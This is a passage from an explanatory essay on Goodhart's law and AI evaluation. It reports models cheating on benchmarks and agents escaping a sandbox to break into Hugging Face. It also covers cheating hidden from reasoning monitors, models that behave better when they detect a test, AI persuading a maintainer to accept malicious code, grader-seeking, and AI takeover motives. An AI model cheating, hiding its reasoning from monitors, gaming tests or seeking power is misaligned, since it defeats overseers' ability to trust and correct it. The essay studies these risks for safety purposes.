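| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so rates on this kind of test seem to be falling. These rates can't be compared with o3's 88%, because o3 had no honest way to win. Rare cheating can still be serious. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

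Measured cheating rates also depend on how thorough the audit is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models had no instruction against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest success rate was only 26.1%. For some models the pass rate was as much as five times the honest rate. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had reported near-perfect results on the same benchmark without an audit for cheating.

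Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, which listed forbidden behavior and warned of automatic failure, the models' cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the instructions. The cheating also shifted from searching for published answers toward probing the test's own systems. An evaluator who checked only for searches for published answers would have overestimated the improvement.

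### When the warning sign becomes a target

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. This works as long as models that cheat tend to mention it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened to this tendency in a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

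According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate, so the penalty was probably the cause.

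If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheats, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled, and a monitor that counted only the openly mentioned cheats would have recorded a fall of about 10%. Training favored reasoning that drew no penalty, much as a blind search favors inputs that a scorer overrates, so this could happen without the model understanding the monitor. Google says it avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and gives this run as an example of why.

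### Models that behave better when tested

In November 2026, peralice ran two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment designed to tempt a model into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

| Model | Cheating, no announcement | Cheating, test announced |
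|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated about an eighth as often as Fable 5.1 when the test was announced, but about 60% as often when it wasn't. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work in a single environment, but they show how a test could be accurate for one version of a model and much too favorable for the next.

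On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan found the same rate for both. Fable 5.2 exploited a flaw in the grader on one ordinary programming task. peralice tentatively thinks that the two models overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 does better mainly in tests it can distinguish from real work.

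On the benchmark, peralice also nearly underestimated the already low rate of cheating. When the automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first took these for false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. But the numbers in the code differed from those in the descriptions by enough to change what the solutions did.

### Human judgment as a proxy

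A person checking an AI system's work often can't verify every claim, so they rely partly on how convincing the explanation is. People learned to use this proxy on arguments made by other people. A person who immediately answers every objection with relevant detail has usually had to learn something about the subject. An AI system can produce the same detail in seconds for either side of a question, so the detail may no longer be much evidence that the speaker is right.

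The best evidence on how far AI can move human judgment is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). Across 18,978 text conversations, AI changed people's views more than champion debaters did. The researchers also recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved views by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. In another study, with real donations, AI raised nearly three times as much money. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, its advantage disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from delivering more material in the time available.

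*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deception. If AI changed people's minds by giving better reasons, their judgment was working properly.

Some evidence suggests, though, that people scrutinize AI differently. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in arguing with something they believed couldn't be persuaded. Arguing back is one way people test a claim, so a judge's record against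 human opponents may overstate how well the judge will do against a machine.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker effects in a more natural setting. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force people into such conversations, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. Success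 in a persuasion study therefore seems to be a poor proxy for influence in the world.

This is reassuring for voters, but less so for people who evaluate AI systems. Their job is to read answers closely, so their situation is more like the openly persuasive conversation than the eight weeks of casual use. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade an evaluator to accept bad work. But the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, a model tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Persuading the maintainer was a step toward solving the task.

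### Does a correlation measured beforehand still mean anything?

Pupils who sit at the front of a classroom tend to get better grades. If a teacher moved the weakest pupils to the front, the correlation would probably disappear, even though the original measurement was correct. That measurement covered only pupils who chose their own seats, so it couldn't show what would happen if a teacher assigned the seats.

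How much information the test still provides depends on how many of the tested agents can respond to it. Suppose half of all agents are careful and half are careless, and a test passes 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones. Now suppose some careless agents recognize the test and change their behavior while it lasts, so that they pass as often as careful ones.

| Careless agents that recognize the test | Chance that an agent that passes is careful | Chance that an agent that fails is careless |
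|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 64% | 83% |
| Nine in ten | 52% | 64% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Once every careless agent recognizes the test, the result no longer helps distinguish careless agents from careful ones. Until then, a failure is better evidence than a pass. Gray Swan's 62.8% cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore easier to interpret than its 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The low rate might mean that the model rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats in tests like these.

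The original correlation doesn't show which row applies, because people may have measured it on systems that couldn't recognize a test. The correlation is most reliable where faking a result is harder than achieving it, as with a computer-checked mathematical proof, provided the agent can't alter the checker.

Evaluators can also measure how a model responds to being tested by giving it the same task with and without an announcement that it is a test. In peralice's experiment, the announcement lowered cheating by 4 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and by 27 for Fable 5.2. The figure for Fable 5.2 may be too low, because the model could have suspected a test in some of the runs without the announcement.

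## Does the fixed-population picture make the risk from AI look too small or too large?

Lewis's picture is reassuring because the candidate with the highest score, though seldom the best, is still very good. Someone who applied the picture to AI might expect a system with slightly wrong goals to produce a slightly worse future. Many writers on AI risk find that far too optimistic. Others think these writers exaggerate the danger by treating every small error in a system's goals as the start of a disaster.

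### Do small differences in values stay small?

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If a designer left out just one thing people care about, such as their dislike of boredom, the best future by the remaining standards might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more general version of the claim, in which slightly different sets of values tend to lead to very different outcomes when something optimizes each to an extreme.

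This account depends heavily on extreme optimization. Carlsmith considers an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted ideas of all three. In ordinary work it would act much like a system with the right ideas, because both sets of ideas mostly recommend the same actions there. If the system searched far outside ordinary situations, they would recommend different ones. A fixed population doesn't contain the options such a search would find, so someone who thinks only about picking from one will underestimate the difference. The stock example of an AI that wants paperclips obscures the role of extreme optimization, because human values and a desire for paperclips differ so much that even weak optimization for paperclips would produce almost nothing people care about.

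Carlsmith also gives cases where the claim fails. Someone who wanted at least one paperclip would be completely satisfied with a world full of them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with almost any lifeless universe. And an AI that gave some weight to what humans want might leave them quite well off, even if most of its goals were different. He thinks that examples like Yudkowsky's and general warnings like Russell's don't yet show when values are fragile and when they aren't.

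A commenter on Carlsmith's essay supplied part of the missing condition. Suppose an AI's estimate of an outcome's value is within ε of the true value for every possible outcome. The AI can overrate the outcome it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best outcome by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. On a scale from 0 to 100 with errors of at most 1, the AI loses at most 2 points, however hard it optimizes. Strong optimization therefore causes harm only when the estimates are close in familiar cases and far off somewhere else, like those of the reward models that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Nobody has measured whether the values an AI learns from people would stay close to those people's values in the unfamiliar situations that a very powerful system could create.

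Fragility matters less to the question of whether an AI would try to seize power. Carlsmith points out that if a takeover were easy, even an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted in a world run by humans might act to gain the other 1%. If a takeover were hard, fragility could give an AI more reason to gamble on one, because an AI with slightly different values might see a future that humans had optimized as nearly worthless. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power and resources could weaken that motive.

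### Errors that are not noise

Kwa and colleagues modeled a proxy score as true value plus an independent error. One critic of an early version of their work thought the independence assumption was implausible for AI. An expert can usually judge roughly how good an AI safety proposal is. But if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's approval is no longer evidence of quality, and the error doesn't behave like random noise. Similarly, smiles usually indicate that people are happy, but not in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people.

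Kwa and his coauthor Thomas replied that they had assumed independence on purpose, to study regressional Goodhart alone and to show that selection can fail even when the errors are unrelated to true value. They thought extremal Goodhart was probably more important overall, but they knew of no simple assumption that would capture it. This is a good defense of the theorem, but it doesn't justify using the theorem as a forecast. With independent errors, selection can't produce a result worse than the population average. A manipulative proposal can be much worse than average, so the model leaves out the cases people worry about most.

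The model's reassuring result also depends on the error being independent of true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the independent error follows one with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting harder then always helps. Removing the error for every candidate whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average, in either direction, makes the proxy more accurate and raises its correlation with true value from 0.45 to 0.52.

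| Keep only candidates that score above | Average true value, same error for everyone | Average true value, no error for the best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

With the more accurate proxy, stricter selection makes the result worse. Excellent candidates no longer get lucky overestimates, so they need a true value above 4 to score above 4, and only about one candidate in 30,000 has that. About one in 55 is an ordinary candidate whose large error lifts its score above 4, so ordinary candidates make up nearly all of the top scorers. At much higher thresholds the average slowly rises again, but only toward 1. Kwa and Thomas discuss a version of this example as a warning that bell-curve errors are safe only if good candidates get overrated as much as ordinary ones do.

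To apply either model to an AI system, a developer would need to know which outputs have the largest errors. The independent model is a fair guide if those outputs are a random sample of all outputs, but not if they are mostly ones the system shaped to score well with its judge.

### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't know beforehand where more optimization will start to do harm. It describes two gaps between what a developer wants and what a trained system does. The developer can't write down the goal exactly, and training doesn't fully achieve even the written objective, because the network has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops short of the optimum.

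In the theorems that Maier and colleagues build on, as in Kwa and colleagues' model, strong optimization can become useless or harmful if very large gaps between the proxy and the true goal are more common than very large amounts of true value. Nobody can calculate whether this condition holds, because nobody has a formula for the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in any of the many ways that the proxy doesn't restrict. They therefore want a limit on optimization, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting model size.

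The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and the argument from them to a default is informal. The work also relies on the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers, which can mislead. Maier and colleagues describe optimization as useless once that correlation falls to zero. In the bell-curve example with an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation is only 0.38 within the top 1% and approaches zero farther out, yet the top scorer's expected true value keeps rising.

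A developer who can't predict the breaking point might still notice when they reach it. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held far beyond the results they had fitted it to, and chicken breeders changed what they selected for once they saw the harm. The researchers and the breeders both had a measure of true value, or a stand-in for one, that they weren't optimizing. Maier and colleagues doubt that this would work with capable agents. A system with almost any goal does better if it stays in operation, so it has reason to resist correction, and the first visible failure might be irreversible. This is a serious worry about agents that act in the world, but it applies much less to a system whose outputs people test before using them.

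The proposed limit is also hard to set in practice, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a given limit lies below it. The argument supports taking small steps and checking carefully after each one, but this helps only if the developer has a measure of true value that stays reliable as optimization gets stronger.

### Faces with noses

Grace (2022) thinks the boredom example exaggerates the danger, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. By the same standard, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses, and nearly all the faces they generate look normal. A philosopher who lists human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose. Networks that learn from many examples make smaller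 errors of a different kind. If Grace is right, learning mostly avoids the kind of omission described by the theorems about incomplete objectives.

Grace adds that an AI's values don't have to match human values exactly. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other human. People also learn much of what they value from a limited number of examples, so machine learning might produce errors of about the same size, and more data could shrink them. She makes one large exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the goals it is trained on, because its real values could be almost anything.

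Critics replied that drawing typical faces is the wrong test. StyleGAN2-ADA, a program of the kind Grace had in mind, trains a generator to draw faces and a discriminator to distinguish those drawings from photographs. If the generator's random inputs are all zero, their most probable value, it draws an ordinary face. But an AI that chooses the plan that scores highest on its values is using those values to evaluate plans, much as the discriminator evaluates images. The comparable test would be to search for the image that the discriminator scores as most face-like, and that image might not look like a face. Similar searches against image classifiers mostly produced unrecognizable pictures.

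One participant illustrated the difference with essays. The essay to which a language model assigns the highest probability would be about one word long, or the same word over and over if the calculation corrected for length. Someone who wants an excellent essay, rather than a typical one, needs a judge that can still recognize quality in essays unlike any it has seen.

Grace's defenders answered that nobody has to search for the highest-scoring face. Image generators have improved enormously without maximizing any "face score", and future AI systems could work the same way. The risk therefore depends on how a system uses what it has learned. Developers now train language models first to imitate human text, which resembles drawing typical faces, and then use reinforcement learning to push the models toward high scores. Grace's comparison fits the first stage much better than the second.

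Faces are also unusually easy to judge. Almost anyone can spot a badly drawn one, so developers can find and correct the errors. People are much worse at recognizing a good plan for an economy or a laboratory. An AI that learned from their judgments might learn to produce plans that look good to them, whether or not the plans are good, and training it on more of those judgments wouldn't fix the problem.

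### Good on average

In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, Ege Erdil also objected that a good average record doesn't limit the harm from rare failures. If a face generator produced a monster once in a quadrillion images, nobody would be harmed and its developers could retrain it, but if a powerful AI failed catastrophically even that rarely, there might be no chance to retrain it.

Suppose a system makes a disastrous decision once in a million. A test of 10,000 decisions would almost certainly find nothing wrong. If people then used the system for ten million decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99.995%. This assumes the failures are independent, but copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so an unusual event could make all of them fail at once.

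Erdil gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example of how unfamiliar situations expose errors. Its developers rewarded it only for winning, so it made pointless moves once it was far ahead. It also played badly in artificial positions that never arise in real games. Erdil mentioned Redwood Research too, an AI safety group that tried to stop a language model from writing stories in which anyone got hurt, but couldn't make the model as reliable as the group wanted.

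The other speaker thought Erdil was giving up too much of the original argument. If 99.9999% of a system's actions were good, people would be far better off than with a system that steered steadily toward a terrible world. Erdil partly agreed. He was less worried about AI than Grace was, and objected to her reasoning more than to her conclusion. Good average behavior does make a system that steers toward a terrible world less likely. Estimating the remaining danger requires knowing how often the worst failures occur in real use, how much damage each does, and whether people can stop the system after the first one. Tests on ordinary cases give little information about any of these.

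### Must an agent maximize its own evaluations?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks many of these arguments misdescribe what it means to have values. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about whether she *judges* that he works hard. A boy who cares about her judgment gains from any trick that fools her, and will find one if he is clever enough, whereas a boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for tricks.

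In Turner's account, values guide an agent's search, but the agent doesn't search for whatever would excite those values the most. Someone who likes candy doesn't look for the stimulus that would most strongly activate the candy-loving part of their brain. Values therefore don't have to be exact. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. An AI that wanted diamonds, and could think about its own thinking, would avoid lines of thought likely to deceive it, because deceiving itself wouldn't produce diamonds.

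If this is right, the image searches are a poor model of an agent, because they look for a scorer's errors while Turner's agent tries to avoid its own. This view also fits everyday experience, in which people act on imprecise values for decades without being ruined by them.

The best answer to Turner is that the second boy won't cheat, but the mother may not manage to produce him. She might instead get a boy who loves difficulty, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who wants an AI to make diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or for seeking pretty, transparent stones. An AI trained in the second way could later fill the universe with quartz. It would pursue the wrong goal with great skill, without deceiving itself or anyone else. Real agents compare only two or three plans at a time, but that doesn't help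 much, because the process that suggests those plans has already done most of the selecting.

Turner replied that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and that an agent that loves diamonds will still love them if one small component of that love is removed. His critic accepted this but pointed out that quartz is a different target, not a diamond with a component missing. Turner's argument rules out one source of danger, the agent that exploits its own judge, but doesn't answer Grace's question of how close the learned values are to the intended ones.

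Researchers can now test which kind of agent training produces. Turner predicted in 2022 that reinforcement learning would not create systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake. He later cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he came to think reward-seeking was more likely than he had thought in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

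In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their *grader*, the automated process that scores their work, when it disagrees with their developers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers implanted the beliefs through training because models often recognize a preference stated in the instructions as a test.

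They used saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that contained no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the relative influence of users and developers changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. OpenAI also lists evidence that checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, like those of o3, reason about graders without prompting.

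These results weaken the hope that rewarding a model for good work will make it care about the work, but they don't refute Turner's prediction. Højmark and colleagues measured whether beliefs about the grader change a model's behavior, which can happen even if the model doesn't value reward above everything else or tamper with the reward signal. A model might also seek the grader's approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The effect varied between tasks, and safety training might reduce it. Still, the late checkpoint resembles the first boy more than the second, and the resemblance grew with more training.

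### When extremes go together

A 2026 essay offers a different reason for hope, based on Arnold Schwarzenegger's success as a champion bodybuilder, film star, state governor and real-estate millionaire. If the world had about 100,000 elite positions and they went to random people among eight billion, the expected number of people holding four of them would be about 10⁻¹¹. The essay counts four or five such people in history. Its explanation is that success in one field can cause success in the next: bodybuilding made Schwarzenegger famous, fame got him into films, and films helped him win an election. This makes extremes go together more often than ordinary correlations suggest. The essay raises the possibility that AI training works the same way, so that pushing a model to be extremely helpful would also make it honest and willing to accept correction.

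Lewis claimed that the best at one thing is seldom the best at another. Schwarzenegger isn't a counterexample, because he was among the best bodybuilders ever but few would call him the best actor or governor. The tiny expected number comes from treating the fields as unrelated, but Lewis doesn't make that assumption.

The essay is right, though, that a correlation among ordinary candidates doesn't determine what happens at the extreme. In the earlier example of a rare glitch, one candidate in 10,000 got a score of 20 whatever its true value. If the same event also raised true value to 20, the winner would be far better than the bell-curve model predicts, but the other 9,999 candidates would look the same in both cases.

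Some evidence suggests that traits in language models move together, which is reassuring only if training pushes them in a good direction. A model trained on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity was about as harmless as one trained on a long list of rules. But when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give malicious advice and to say that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat also caused bad traits to spread.

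The essay leaves the question open and proposes measuring how willing models are to accept correction as their reward becomes extremely high. Finding that helpful models are usually also honest wouldn't settle it, because that finding would only cover ordinary levels of optimization. The link between Schwarzenegger's successes is plain, since fame creates opportunities. For an AI system, someone would have to show that whatever raises the score also produces the other good traits. Rewarding correct answers might do that, but rewarding answers that please people might produce flattery instead.

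### When the score nearly equals the goal

In mathematics, strong optimization has gone far beyond existing examples and produced excellent results. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The same month, an Anthropic model built a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*. Computer proof checkers, which verify every logical step, accepted OpenAI's main result and a formal version of Anthropic's proof.

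These proofs are new extremes in Lewis's terms. Both questions had been open for decades, so no one could have selected the answers from existing papers. If strong search in unfamiliar territory were harmful in itself, it should have failed here.

It succeeded because the score and the goal are almost the same thing. The checker passes a proof only if every step is valid, however strange the proof is, whereas a reward model can give a high score to strange text that is worthless. The checker's errors stay close to zero even for proofs unlike anything a person has written. The 2ε argument shows that hard optimization is safe under this condition, so developers can search as hard as they like without first estimating how much optimization would start to make the results worse.

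Proof checking still leaves small gaps. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement matches the problem they meant. If someone made a mistake in a definition, a search could prove an easier statement and still pass. An agent that could alter the checker could pass without a proof. Mathematicians also value proofs that explain why a result is true, and rewarding a search only for validity does nothing to favor such proofs.

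The proofs therefore count against the view that optimizing far beyond familiar examples must end badly. They give little support to the view that roughly learned values are safe, because a proof checker is exact and isn't learned from examples. How far the success extends depends on how many of the things people want from AI can be checked this rigorously. Developers can sometimes prove that a program will never crash with a memory error, but nobody can yet prove that a treatment plan is right for a patient or that a new law will do more good than harm.
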